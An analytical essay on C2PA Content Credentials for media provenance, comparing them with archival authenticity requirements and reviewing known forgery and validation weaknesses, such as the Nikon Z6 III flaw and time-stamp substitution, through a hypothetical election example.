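The Creator Assertions Working Group's main tool is the identity assertion, which has its own signature. The campaign would list the hashes of other assertions in the credential, including the hard binding, and sign the list with its own key. Nobody could then move the campaign's signature to another video without detection. *Identity Assertion* describes this as a reason for trust independent of the claim's signature. Each identity assertion has exactly one signer, so the candidate and the campaign would need separate assertions if both wanted to sign.

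An organisation can sign with an X.509 certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* gives a news publisher as an example, and a campaign could sign this way too. An individual can instead use an identity claims aggregator, a service that collects evidence such as verified websites, social media accounts or official identity documents and issues a signed credential. The woman could use one to attach her name to the phone video, but she doesn't have to.

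A validator must decide separately whether to trust these identities. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that a valid signature on an aggregator's credential proves only that whoever controls the aggregator's identifier signed it. Anyone can create some kinds of identifier, so an attacker could set up an aggregator and use it to issue a credential for a false name. The initiative's software library therefore trusts only aggregators on an explicit list. For the official video, a voter's validator would have to accept both the editing program's certificate and the campaign's identity credential before it could reasonably display the campaign's name as verified.

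### Redaction and exclusion ranges

The phone's credential may reveal more than the woman wants to make public, since its location data could show where she stood or, in a video recorded at home, where she lives. C2PA therefore permits redaction, the removal of assertions from an ingredient's credential. Its explainer gives the example of a human rights organisation that receives footage of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it.

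When the campaign makes the official version, the editing program can delete the phone's location assertion, but it must list the deletion in the new claim. The list keeps the assertion's label, so a viewer can see that location information was removed but not what the location was. The phone's signature is still valid because it covers the phone's original claim, which contains a hash of the location assertion rather than the assertion itself. The validator finds the deletion listed in the newer claim and accepts that the assertion is missing.

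The remaining hash could leak information. If an assertion contained only a town's name, someone could hash the names of all nearby towns and look for a match. C2PA allows a program to add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before hashing it. If the random bytes are deleted along with the assertion, this guessing becomes impractical.

Limits on redaction protect the file's history. Nobody may redact a hard binding or an actions assertion, and a claim can't redact its own assertions. For example, a broadcaster that used the official version in a news report could remove the campaign's thumbnail, but not the campaign's record that it had shortened the recording.

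Exclusion ranges are parts of the file that the hard binding leaves out of the hash. They exist mainly because the credential is inside the file and contains the file's hash, so a hash of the whole file would have to cover itself. The program therefore leaves out the space that the credential occupies.

A program may also leave ordinary metadata out of the hash, which can help with privacy. If the phone excluded its Exif data, the woman could later delete her location without breaking the hard binding, but a stranger could just as easily replace it with a false one. C2PA recommends including metadata in the hash where possible, and has validators report any exclusion beyond the credential itself. It also requires programs to ensure that changes to excluded data can't alter how software interprets the file. If a validator reports an extra exclusion, the signature may not protect everything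 in the file.

### What C2PA says the checks cannot show

According to C2PA's explainer for version 2.4, Content Credentials show whether provenance data are well-formed and free of tampering, whether the credential is valid and trusted, and whether it belongs to the file. They do not establish "whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". The explainer also states that, for the picture and sound themselves, "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

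If the phone's clock was a day behind when the woman filmed the rally, the phone would sign the wrong date and every check could still succeed. The same explainer describes the icon on a verified file as a signal that the file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". This matches C2PA's definition of authenticity as verifiable freedom from tampering, but few voters who see the icon will know that definition.

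## Content Credentials measured against the archival requirements

Suppose the campaign gives the phone video and its official version to a state archive after the election, and both still have Content Credentials that validate. An archivist has to decide whether to presume the files are authentic, and later whether the archive can attest to its own copies. The table compares each of the eleven InterPARES requirements with what a credential provides.

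| Requirement | Does a Content Credential meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.1, record attributes | In part | It records the device or program, the edits and usually a time. Names of people are optional, and C2PA has no standard assertion for the addressee, the responsible office or the archival bond. |
| A.2, access privileges | Left to an institution | A successful check shows that nobody changed the file after signing. Only the organisation can decide who may edit, move or delete it. |
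| A.3, loss and corruption | In part | A failed hash reveals corruption but does not prevent it, and restoring the file takes a backup. |
| A.4, media and technology | Left to an institution | Someone has to move the file to new storage and new formats, and converting it breaks the hard binding. |
| A.5, documentary forms | Left to an institution | C2PA fixes the form of the credential, not the form of a campaign's videos or statements. |
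| A.6, authentication | In part | A signature is a means of authentication. The organisation still has to decide which records need one and who may sign. |
| A.7, authoritative record | Left to an institution | Every version can have a valid credential, so a successful check does not identify the official one. |
| A.8, transfer | In part | An embedded credential travels with the file. Correspondence about the file does not. |
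| B.1, controls | In part | A matching hash shows that a transfer left the data unchanged, but not who held the file or how securely. |
| B.2, documentation of copying | In part | A new credential can record the date of a conversion, the software and the source file. Naming a responsible person is optional, and someone has to judge what the conversion lost. |
| B.3, archival description | Left to an institution | A credential covers the history of one file. A description explains the context of a whole body of records. |

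A credential fully meets none of the eleven requirements. Most of them concern what an organisation does, which no data structure inside a file could satisfy, so this is hardly a fault in the standard. A partial match is still useful under the benchmark requirements, A.1 to A.8, because they are cumulative. But an archive must meet all of the baseline requirements, so it has to supply whatever the credential leaves out.

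Content Credentials do best on integrity. MacNeil found that the organisations in the InterPARES case studies were similarly more concerned with protecting the integrity of their records than with establishing identity.

A credential can be better evidence of integrity than a chain of custody. In the earlier example, the archivist's trust in the campaign's copy of the phone video depended on four steps, each 95 per cent likely, which together came to about 81 per cent. If the phone's credential validates when the file reaches the archive, the archivist no longer needs to know whether the campaign's access controls worked or its log was complete, because altering the picture or sound at any step would have caused a hash mismatch. The archivist still has to trust the phone's signing system and the validator. Even if the chance that both are sound were only 90 per cent, the credential would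 be better evidence than the campaign's records. These figures are invented, but the comparison shows why an archivist should want the phone's credential.

### File history and archival context

C2PA's idea of provenance has moved further from the archival one. C2PA's security considerations define a file's origin as the software or device that first created it. Version 2.0 removed people and organisations from the core standard, a change C2PA (2024) summarized on a slide headed "The How not the Who".

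Identical files held by different people can have the same provenance in one sense but not in the other. Suppose the woman sends her video, unaltered, to the campaign and to a local newspaper. Both copies contain the same data and the same credential, so a validator reports the same history for each. To an archivist, they are two records with different creators and purposes. The date the newspaper received its copy could show whether its reporter had the whole sentence before writing that the candidate had promised to save the hospital. The credential doesn't record that date, because emailing a file adds no entry to it.

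The archival bond is missing for a related reason. The official version's credential refers to the phone video, but only as an ingredient, meaning something that went into making the file. C2PA distinguishes three kinds of ingredient: a parent, from which someone made the file; a component, such as a clip within a longer video; and an input, such as the prompt for an AI model. None of these shows which records belong to the same activity. The campaign's emails about the cut contributed nothing to the picture or sound, so they would not normally appear as ingredients.

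Even the full recording may be missing, so a viewer could learn from the credential that a longer source existed but be unable to watch it.

A campaign could narrow this gap by putting a file number in a C2PA custom assertion and by using C2PA's hard binding for collections of files to cover the whole folder on the rally. But a file number is useful only to someone who can consult the campaign's filing system. A collection hash covers only the files that exist when someone computes it, whereas the archival bond extends to each new record as the activity continues. In MacNeil's terms, a Content Credential is much closer to a certificate of authenticity, which attests to an individual record, than to an archival description, which attests collectively to the records and their relationships.

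### Unchanged data and an unchanged message

An archivist's judgment of a video can be the opposite of C2PA's result. An archivist would accept a recompressed copy of the phone video for most purposes, although it fails C2PA's check. The campaign's official version passes that check, but an archivist would reject it as a copy of the woman's recording.

MacNeil describes the archival approach as preserving a record's authority as an instrument rather than its purity as a text, but accepts that its authority may depend on its purity. It probably does for a disputed political video, because a forensic analyst needs data as close as possible to what the camera recorded. C2PA's strict test works well for such a video, but poorly for a thirty-year-old video that an archive has had to convert.

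An archive that converts the file can sign a new credential that lists the original as an ingredient, records the conversion, and includes the result of the last check on the old credential. This is close to Duranti's proposal that a recipient verify a signature on arrival, note the result in the metadata, and then stop relying on the signature. Under either method, later readers can't repeat the original check unless the archive also keeps the original file. But C2PA's method lets them check that nobody has altered the archive's note, at least while the archive's own signature remains valid.

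MacNeil's conclusions from the case studies also support a standard that records changes, because they suggest that archivists should focus less on whether a record can be changed and more on whether its system can track changes. An actions assertion tracks changes to a single file, so it doesn't replace an organisation's audit trail, which can also record who deleted a file or changed its access permissions. However, in several of the case studies MacNeil's team could not establish what the audit trails recorded, so an archivist should not assume that an organisation's log is more complete than the assertion.

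### Signers and custodians

A signer joins C2PA's system by having a product assessed, and the authority that issued the signer's certificate can later revoke it. But the signer does not promise to keep the video or to answer questions about it ten years later.

A trusted custodian accepts both duties. C2PA also has no test for whether a signer has a motive to alter the records, so the campaign could meet every condition for signing the official version and still be a poor custodian of the woman's recording.

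"Authentication" also means less in C2PA's system than it does to an archivist. MacNeil notes that in public-key systems it means only proving identity and ownership of a key over a network, which falls short of an archivist's authoritative declaration about the record. If an intern exports an unapproved draft from the campaign's editing program, the draft gets as good a credential as the final version. Under Requirement A.6, the campaign would decide who may authenticate a video on its behalf, but the program's signature alone can't show that the campaign followed such a rule.

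Archival custody is harder to use for checking copies that circulate outside the archive. A voter who receives a copy of a video from a stranger has to find out whether an archive holds the original, ask for it, and wait for an answer. A validator can check the copy's Content Credentials in seconds, and the voter does not have to trust anyone who passed it on.

### The Arizona photographs

On 13 January 2025, the opening day of Arizona's legislature, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes announced a pilot with Microsoft and the provenance company Truepic. His office took photographs that day with Microsoft's Content Integrity Tools, which attached Content Credentials, and used Truepic's technology to display them to the public. The announcement, *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), assured voters that media from the office with valid credentials would be authentic.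 Fontes compared the credentials to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos". The announcement warned that not all official media would have credentials, but did not mention that the credentials could expire.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that one of the pilot's images validated in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed validation in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify and Adobe's Content Authenticity Inspect. The study attributes such failures partly to expired certificates.

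Expiry alone should not have caused the failure, since a trusted time-stamp would have let the validators judge the certificate by the date of signing. The image may have lacked a time-stamp that they accepted, and a change to the trust list may also have contributed. Both causes would be outside the photograph itself. By September 2025 C2PA had replaced its unofficial list of authorities with one run by its conformance programme, and a certificate that validators accepted under the old list might not be accepted under the new one.

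The cryptography still worked despite the failure. An unchanged file still produces the same hash, and a specialist could still test the signature with the public key in the certificate. But without a reliable date, the specialist could not rule out that someone made the signature after the certificate had expired. A voter would see only that an official photograph had failed the check the state had recommended a year earlier.

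An archivist could settle the matter without relying on the certificate. The same office is responsible for the state's library, archives and public records, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Its staff could compare the published image with the office's own copy and attest that they match. The value of their attestation would depend on how well the office had kept its copy.

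*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* compares how long credentials last with U.S. legal retention periods, which include 22 months for election records and two years for political advertisements. A credential that fails after a year falls at least ten months short of the first period and about a year short of the second.

The study calls this incompatible with the legal requirements, which overstates the conflict. Those rules require records to be kept, and an election office that keeps a file unchanged has kept the record even if the file's credential has expired. The 22-month rule probably doesn't apply to the Arizona photograph, since the rule covers records of registration and voting. Expiry becomes a problem when whoever keeps the file relies on the credential to prove, near the end of the retention period, that the file is the one originally stored.

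### Renewing a credential

In September 2025, before the Arizona image failed, C2PA published a reply to questions about expiry. It said that a missing time-stamp can be added later, provided the certificate is still valid, and that more can be added over the years if necessary. The keeper can also add a certificate-status record showing that the issuer had not revoked the certificate. C2PA equates the combination with the level of the European Union's signature standards intended for long-term archiving.

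C2PA's security considerations state that credentials "can be validated indefinitely", even after the certificates behind them have expired. But C2PA's own reply indicates that this is true only if someone obtained a trusted time-stamp while the certificates were still valid.

Suppose a television station runs the official video as an advertisement on 20 October 2026 and has to keep it for two years. If the editing program did not obtain a time-stamp, the credential lapses with the program's certificate on 31 March 2027, more than eighteen months before the period ends. To prevent this, someone would have to:

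- notice the missing time-stamp and find out when the certificate expires;
- obtain a time-stamp before that date, from an authority that validators accept;
- obtain the certificate's status while the issuer still provides it;
- add both to the station's file without changing the video, and confirm that the result validates;
- check again whenever the trust lists, the standard or the accepted algorithms change.

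Copies that viewers had already downloaded would not contain the additions. The remedy also works only if nobody has substituted a different time-stamp, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that such a substitution can go undetected.

These tasks are the ordinary record-keeping that requirements A.3 and A.4 describe. C2PA's approach is therefore adequate for an institution that manages its files well. It is much less useful to a campaign, which may have no staff left by the following March. If an archive first receives the video in the summer of 2027, it is too late to save the credential. The archive can obtain a time-stamp for the file on arrival, which would show that this version existed by that date, and take responsibility for the file from then on. But the new time-stamp can't show that the file is unchanged since the campaign released it.

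### Libraries and archives working with C2PA

In *AI-Generated Images as an Emergent Record Format*, Bushey (2023) reviewed the literature on AI-generated images and found that it lacked archival and record-keeping knowledge. Archivists have since begun to work directly on provenance standards. In January 2025 the Library of Congress formed C2PA for G+LAM, a community of practice for government, libraries, archives and museums. Potter, Brador and Murray, who work at the Library, describe quarterly meetings and fourteen "user stories", or questions about how C2PA might help in digital preservation.

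Several of these questions concern gaps in the table. The group asks how C2PA might link a derivative file to its authentic original, and what an archive should do when incoming files already have credentials. It also asks whether an archive could use C2PA to certify that the copies it makes for researchers are accurate and complete, which would help with its attestation under the baseline requirements. Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, told the Library's team that feedback from preservation specialists was welcome while the specification was still in development.

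The community has not committed to the standard. When a reader of the Library's blog warned against promising more than C2PA can deliver, the Library replied that C2PA was not the only way to document authenticity and provenance, and that the group would also document how existing preservation systems store this information.

In February 2026 the group released a white paper, which Murray describes as a call for libraries, archives and museums to keep their digital collections authentic, transparent and verifiable. According to Brador's abstract, it is not a how-to manual and does not argue for or against the use of AI. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), the slides from a webinar on the paper, sets out four lines of work: research and development, partnerships, advocacy with industry and users, and open publication of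 results. The slides also list limited institutional capacity as one of the main difficulties, which matters for any plan that requires staff to monitor certificates. Murray and Sternfeld define authentic content as genuine and unaltered but not necessarily factually correct, a definition that both archivists and C2PA could accept.

More detailed advice comes from the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a US group that includes the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian Institution. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft published for comment on 26 August, offers six criteria for how an institution handles authenticity and provenance data:

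- awareness of the data;
- resistance to tampering;
- the link between data and content;
- attribution of AI use;
- what users can see and confirm;
- whether the data can outlast the system that holds them.

The draft describes four levels for each criterion. An institution first plans what it needs, then defines how to do it, then requires staff to do it consistently, and finally tests whether it works. The levels measure the institution's capacity, not the sophistication of its technology, and an institution can reach the highest level without any outside verification service. The draft suggests that some institutions extend their existing records in PREMIS, an international standard for preservation metadata, instead of adopting signatures and external trust services. An institution that does use signatures should have a procedure for checks that fail because a certificate has expired,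 which would have covered the Arizona photograph.

An appendix gives a draft crosswalk between PREMIS and C2PA. If an archivist adjusts the colour of a scanned photograph, PREMIS records an "image modification" event, and C2PA records the action c2pa.adjustedColor. Both can record the date and the software. PREMIS represents the source file as a linked object, and C2PA represents it as an ingredient. For integrity, PREMIS stores fixity information such as a hash, while C2PA uses the content binding and the signed claim. The match is looser for human oversight, because PREMIS can name a person in the role of human reviewer, while the suggested place in C2PA is a general description field, possibly with an assertion that discloses AI use.

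The crosswalk works well for events in a file's history. It has no row for custody or the archival bond, although FADGI's glossary defines provenance as information about "the origins, custody, and ownership of an item or collection". An archive could translate much of its PREMIS data into Content Credentials, but would still need its own catalogue to explain where the rally video came from and which other records belong with it.

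The archive could combine the two traditions when it releases a copy. Suppose the candidate runs for governor in 2046, and a journalist asks the archive for the phone video. The archive converts it to a current format, confirms that the sentence about the hospital is complete, documents the conversion and signs the new file. Anyone who later receives the copy from a stranger can check that it is the version the archive released, which a written attestation in the reading room would not allow. The archive can also explain how it obtained the recording, produce the campaign's messages about the cut, and account for twenty years of storage, none of which the signature provides. Lueg, Nichols and Twidale argue that libraries, archives and museums are well placed to guide, and perhaps oversee, systems for establishing authenticity, partly because they can reach members of the public whom technology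 organisations often do not.

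## How a valid credential can be forged or misused

Suppose that five days before the election, an anonymous account posts a photograph of the candidate shaking hands with the owner of a company that wants to buy the county hospital and close it. The candidate says the two have never met. The file has a Content Credential stating that a camera captured the picture, and a validator accepts the credential. Premise 1 implies that a camera of the stated kind recorded the picture and that nobody has changed the file since, but a credential can pass every check even when one or both of these claims are false.

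### The Nikon Z6 III

In late August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Adam Horshack, a Z6 III owner, had found a fault in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one picture. The mode accepted an image from a camera without Content Credentials, and the Z6 III signed the result as if it had captured everything in it.

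Nikon suspended the signing service on 5 September and apologized without describing the fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack then went further by getting the camera to sign a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane that he had made entirely with AI. The picture, shown in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), passed validation. The camera's software had let a sound key sign an image it should not have, so Horshack did not have to break the cryptography, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* pointed out.

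Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported Nikon's announcement that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued. The revocation hurt honest photographers, whose pictures depended on the same certificates. But the fault had probably existed since the first photograph was signed, so Nikon could not have picked a date before which all signatures were safe.

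Revocation also works only if validators check for it. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the forged images. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* tested one of Horshack's AI images months later. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

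Nikon stopped issuing new credentials within days of the discovery but took about two months to revoke the old ones. If someone had used this fault to forge the handshake photograph, a voter who checked it before the election would have seen a valid credential from a well-known camera maker.

### The security analysis of C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* appeared in April 2026 and was revised in June. Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, wrote it with ten colleagues, one of them from the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme, and did the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols.

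In a formal analysis of this kind, researchers describe each party's steps mathematically and assume an attacker who can intercept, replace and rearrange data but cannot break the cryptography. Software, here the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, then finds every essentially different sequence of events that could have led to a successful check. If the signer and the validator can end up with different values for an item, the protocol does not guarantee that item. According to the abstract of UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), signers and validators in the team's models always agreed on the assertions, but not always on the trusted time-stamp.

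The study evaluates C2PA against five goals. The first two are claimed in C2PA's specifications, and the researchers consider the other three essential for any provenance system.

1. *Claim integrity:* validators can detect tampering with the credential.
2. *Weak file integrity:* validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
3. *Time-stamp agreement:* the signer and the validator agree on the time-stamp.
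4. *Validator consistency:* validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists reach the same result.
5. *Strong file integrity:* validators can detect a change anywhere in the file.

The study concludes that C2PA achieves none of them, although the team's abstract two months earlier credited it with making assertions tamper-evident. The difference comes largely from revocation. Validators do not have to check for revoked certificates, so a thief with a stolen key can sign a new credential that they will accept. A voter who sees the handshake photograph with such a credential will be wrong about where it came from, even though the chain of hashes still works and an engineer might blame poor key management.

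C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect viewers' privacy. The researchers propose that validators download a complete list of revoked certificates, which reveals less about what someone is viewing, but C2PA forbids such lists. The privacy argument is also weaker for people who use a checking website. In *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026) highlights the study's finding that these sites receive the full media file, its provenance data and the user's IP address.

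C2PA's security considerations describe a further defence. A signer can obtain proof of its certificate's status when it signs, so the credential can remain valid even if the certificate is later revoked. An issuer can also revoke only the signatures made after a certain date. If a thief steals a key in November, photographs signed in October should remain valid. This approach would not have worked for Nikon, because the certificate was still valid when the camera signed the pug image.

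#### Time-stamps and excluded data

A time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* shows an image with an altered time-stamp. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date without a warning. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement from such an authority makes a picture look newer. A genuine photograph of the candidate with the company's owner at a charity dinner last spring, before anyone had proposed closing the hospital, could appear to date from last week. The paper suggests putting signed evidence of the time inside the credential, where nobody could replace it.

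Exclusion ranges, the parts of a file that the hash leaves out, can make a picture look older. The security researcher David Buchanan demonstrated this in October 2026 in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, which presents an image whose trusted time-stamp is genuine but earlier than the picture a viewer sees. A forger could use this to date the handshake to the week before the company announced its bid, which would suggest a secret deal. C2PA has validators report unusual exclusions, but none of the tools Buchanan tried flagged anything.

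An uncompromised camera can also leave important data unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the location in an exclusion range. When Golaszewski's team changed the location in a signed photograph, the conforming validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. A photograph of a handshake in a public street could therefore appear to have been taken at a company's headquarters.

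Some file formats need exclusions, so Buchanan decided against recommending that C2PA abolish them. For example, a PNG image contains checksums, short numbers that reveal accidental errors, and software has to update these checksums after it inserts the credential. Buchanan would have C2PA list exactly what each format may exclude and make validators enforce the list. That should stop a signer from excluding the picture. The location would need a separate decision, because C2PA lets devices exclude it for privacy. Golaszewski's team would protect the whole file and use additional signatures when someone needs to remove private data.

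#### Certification and fixes

Besides the Nikon image, the researchers found other cases in which conforming validators disagreed about whether a file was valid or whether AI had generated it. They attribute these disagreements to missing information, such as which version of the standard a credential follows, and to rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. If validators disagreed about the handshake photograph, the candidate's supporters and opponents could each post a screenshot of the result they preferred.

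Certification did not prevent these problems. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the conformance programme set no security requirements for validators and did not examine products' behaviour or source code. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, describe the same programme as a foundation for high-confidence validation. What happened to the Nikon image supports the criticism, at least of validators, although the programme was only months old.

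Young and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions. They value one improvement in version 2.3, which allows a device that signs offline to have a certificate that reflects how secure the device is. But the largest problems remained. The researchers found that revocation checks were still optional in versions up to 2.4, and they changed the location data on the Pixel 10 Pro. By their account, version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of their concerns.

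### Offline signing and secure hardware

When Microsoft generates an image in its own data centre and signs it there, an outsider has little chance of reaching the software or the key. Microsoft also knows that the main assertion, "AI generated this image", is true because its own system generated it. A camera is much easier to tamper with, because its owner may be the forger and has unlimited time to open it, alter its software or look for a fault. If the camera is offline, no outside service can check its condition before it signs.

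Young and colleagues therefore conclude that conventional offline devices cannot support high-confidence results. They recommend secure enclaves, isolated hardware that protects keys and sensitive operations from the rest of the device. An enclave makes a key much harder to steal, but if the picture reaches the enclave through ordinary software, someone who controls that software may be able to get a false picture signed.

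Google's Pixel Camera app holds the higher of C2PA's two security levels. However, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that a compromised Android phone can give an AI-generated image a valid Pixel Camera credential, even though the signing keys never leave the phone's security hardware. A voter would take the image for an unedited photograph from a highly secure camera.

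One remedy is to sign the picture earlier, before the phone's software can touch it. In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. It does not use C2PA's system of trust. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how it works:

- Each camera sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it.
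- When someone takes a photograph, the sensor signs the raw data together with the earliest time at which the capture could have happened.
- The phone's security chip signs the accompanying metadata, and the phone obtains a time-stamp, the latest possible time, as soon as it can.
- If the photographer chooses, Apple's servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it.

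If the two time limits on the handshake photograph were 7:00 and 7:20 p.m. on 28 October, a viewer would know that the sensor recorded it that evening, even if the phone was offline when it took the picture. Apple also analyses the raw data for signs that it did not come from a real sensor. It can revoke all images from one sensor without affecting other owners, which Nikon could not do.

Apple (2026) argues that C2PA is vulnerable at every point in the editing chain because it attaches provenance after capture, and that viewers cannot detect a failure. Apple is promoting its own alternative, but the Nikon and Pixel cases support the criticism. That system signs at the sensor, which should stop an attacker who controls only the phone's software. However, viewers have to trust Apple's servers and a fraud check whose workings Apple keeps secret.

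### Signed pictures of screens

If someone photographs a screen showing an AI-generated image of a candidate shaking hands, the photograph's credential can be correct in every detail. The sensor recorded the light, the time is right, and nobody has changed the file. Apple promises a real photograph from a real sensor at a specific period in time, and a photograph of a screen meets that description. A voter may still wrongly conclude that the candidate was in front of the camera. An accurate time can make the deception worse, because a photograph taken today of a two-year-old picture on a screen gets today's date.

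InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published its design. A few weeks earlier, Buchanan had predicted that Apple's control over its own hardware might push attackers towards photographing screens. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis checks for photographs of screens, although specialist camera apps for journalists and human rights workers have done so for some time.

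Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a depth check in the company's cameras that can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026 the service covers only still photographs, so it would help with the handshake but not with a video of the rally. The signature protects the depth measurement but doesn't make it correct, and the measurement can be wrong in ways that a hash comparison cannot. Some genuine political photographs also have flat subjects. If a reporter photographs a leaked letter, the check should find a flat surface, which would be no reason to doubt the letter.

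### Reversal attacks

The forgeries described so far are meant to make a false picture look real, but a campaign might instead want to make a real picture look false. Young and colleagues call both kinds of deception "reversal attacks."

Suppose the candidate did meet the company's owner, and the handshake photograph is genuine. A supporter uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to the wall behind them, then posts the new version. The tool signs an accurate statement that AI modified part of the image. If a social media platform reduces that statement to a label such as "AI-generated or modified", many voters will conclude that the meeting never happened, even though nobody has forged a credential or made a false assertion.

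Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where the edit occurred and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original. A voter could then see that AI changed some wallpaper but not the two people. This defence works only if the editing tool records where the change was made and the platform preserves and displays that record. A tool that reads only a watermark may not be able to show how much AI changed.

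Such confusion can arise without an attacker. In April 2026 Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, shared a campaign photograph in which some faces were blurred and the writing on several signs was garbled. At least two dozen social media users questioned whether it was real or AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online*. Agency photographs showed a very similar scene, with legible signs and a darker billboard. Swinney's party, the SNP, told the fact-checking charity that it had edited the picture quickly to make the billboard clearer and that the people were "100% real". It did not specifically say whether it had used AI. A credential listing the edits could have answered that question, but a label saying only that AI was used might have made the confusion worse.

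In the opposite attack, someone gives an AI-generated image a credential that labels it as captured by a camera. Young and colleagues describe one that uses a stolen signing certificate. A validator can reject the image if somebody has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date, or it can warn that the signing device had low security. They concede that even a good validator may display the false history if the signer still appears to be in good standing. This also happened with the Nikon image.

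Their general advice is to show the public only high-confidence results. They worked through 60 possible combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, for media that a company had generated and signed online. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of these either the file had a valid credential with a matching hash, or a watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched. Under this rule, a weak watermark reading could not discredit the genuine handshake photograph on its own. But the rule would not filter out a forged credential that passes all the checks.

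### Credentials that watermarks contradict

Some AI image generators put an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Credential validators normally don't look for a watermark, and watermark detectors don't read the credential. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the two disagree. Its main concern is the "Integrity Clash", in which a valid credential describes ordinary editing by a person while a watermark identifies the same image as AI-generated.

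C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that AI made the source image, so a credential can describe only a later edit. The signature is still valid because nobody has altered the record, though it is incomplete. A voter who saw only the credential would probably mistake an AI-generated handshake for an edited photograph.

The researchers generated 500 images with one AI model and prepared versions with and without a watermark and a credential. They also compressed, cropped or degraded some watermarked images before signing them, to imitate ordinary handling. The detector reported the 256-bit watermark as present if at least three-quarters of the bits (192) matched. An image without the watermark would match about half by chance. A check that compared the watermark result with the credential classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

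That result shows that software can find the contradiction when it can read both signals. It is weaker evidence about political photographs, because the whole test set came from one AI model and the researchers knew which watermark to look for. They also signed the files with a certificate they had issued themselves, which C2PA's trust list would not include. The joint check depends on the watermark, so if a forger removes it, the forged handshake looks like any other signed photograph.

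Watermark detectors used by the public have been less dependable. In January, The Intercept (2026) submitted an altered White House image to Google's checker several times. The first result was that Google's AI had manipulated the image, and the third was that the image was not made with Google's AI. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had classified five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

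An error of this kind could discredit a genuine handshake photograph if a platform automatically rejected every credential that a watermark seemed to contradict. An attacker might also copy a watermark onto a real photograph, since researchers have transplanted watermarks from some open-source tools. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) more cautiously treats a conflict between a watermark and a signed history as a reason to investigate.

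### Repairs and remaining limits

C2PA could repair most of the faults in its specification without new cryptography. It could require revocation checks, protect the time inside the signed data, limit exclusions for each file format and give validators stricter common rules. Independent audits would show whether products follow those rules. C2PA could also require AI tools to disclose the origin of their images, though only honest signers would comply. Each repair takes effect only when validators adopt it, and the continued acceptance of the revoked Nikon certificate suggests adoption could be slow.

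Other weaknesses are common to all signature schemes. A signature shows only that someone or something used a key. Revoking a misused key always takes some time, and a forger who finds a fault in a camera can wait until the last weekend of a campaign to exploit it. Better hardware makes such faults rarer and harder to exploit but does not eliminate them, and Young and colleagues expect attackers with the resources of a state to be able to defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. A signature also cannot establish whether the lens faced a person or a screen, which is why Sony measures depth too.

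These weaknesses matter less for the campaign's official video. A camera fault lets a forger claim that a camera took a picture, but it does not give the forger the campaign's signing key. If the campaign guards that key, its signature remains good evidence that it released the video. If somebody misuses the key, the campaign can disown the result the same day.

The handshake photograph comes from a stranger, and its credential identifies at most a type of camera. With five days left, a reporter would learn more by asking the photographer for the other pictures from that evening and finding someone else who was in the room.

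## Why a valid credential does not show that the content is true

Even if C2PA and the camera makers fixed every fault that let a forger sign the handshake photograph, and no signer ever lost control of a key, a valid credential would reliably show only who or what signed a file and what the signer stated about it. Young and colleagues warn that even validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

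A voter who watches a signed video and forms a belief about an event relies on four things:

1. The signer made certain statements about the file.
2. Those statements are correct.
3. The picture and sound give a fair impression of what happened in front of the camera.
4. What happened there is the event that the caption describes.

A signature is evidence only for the first.

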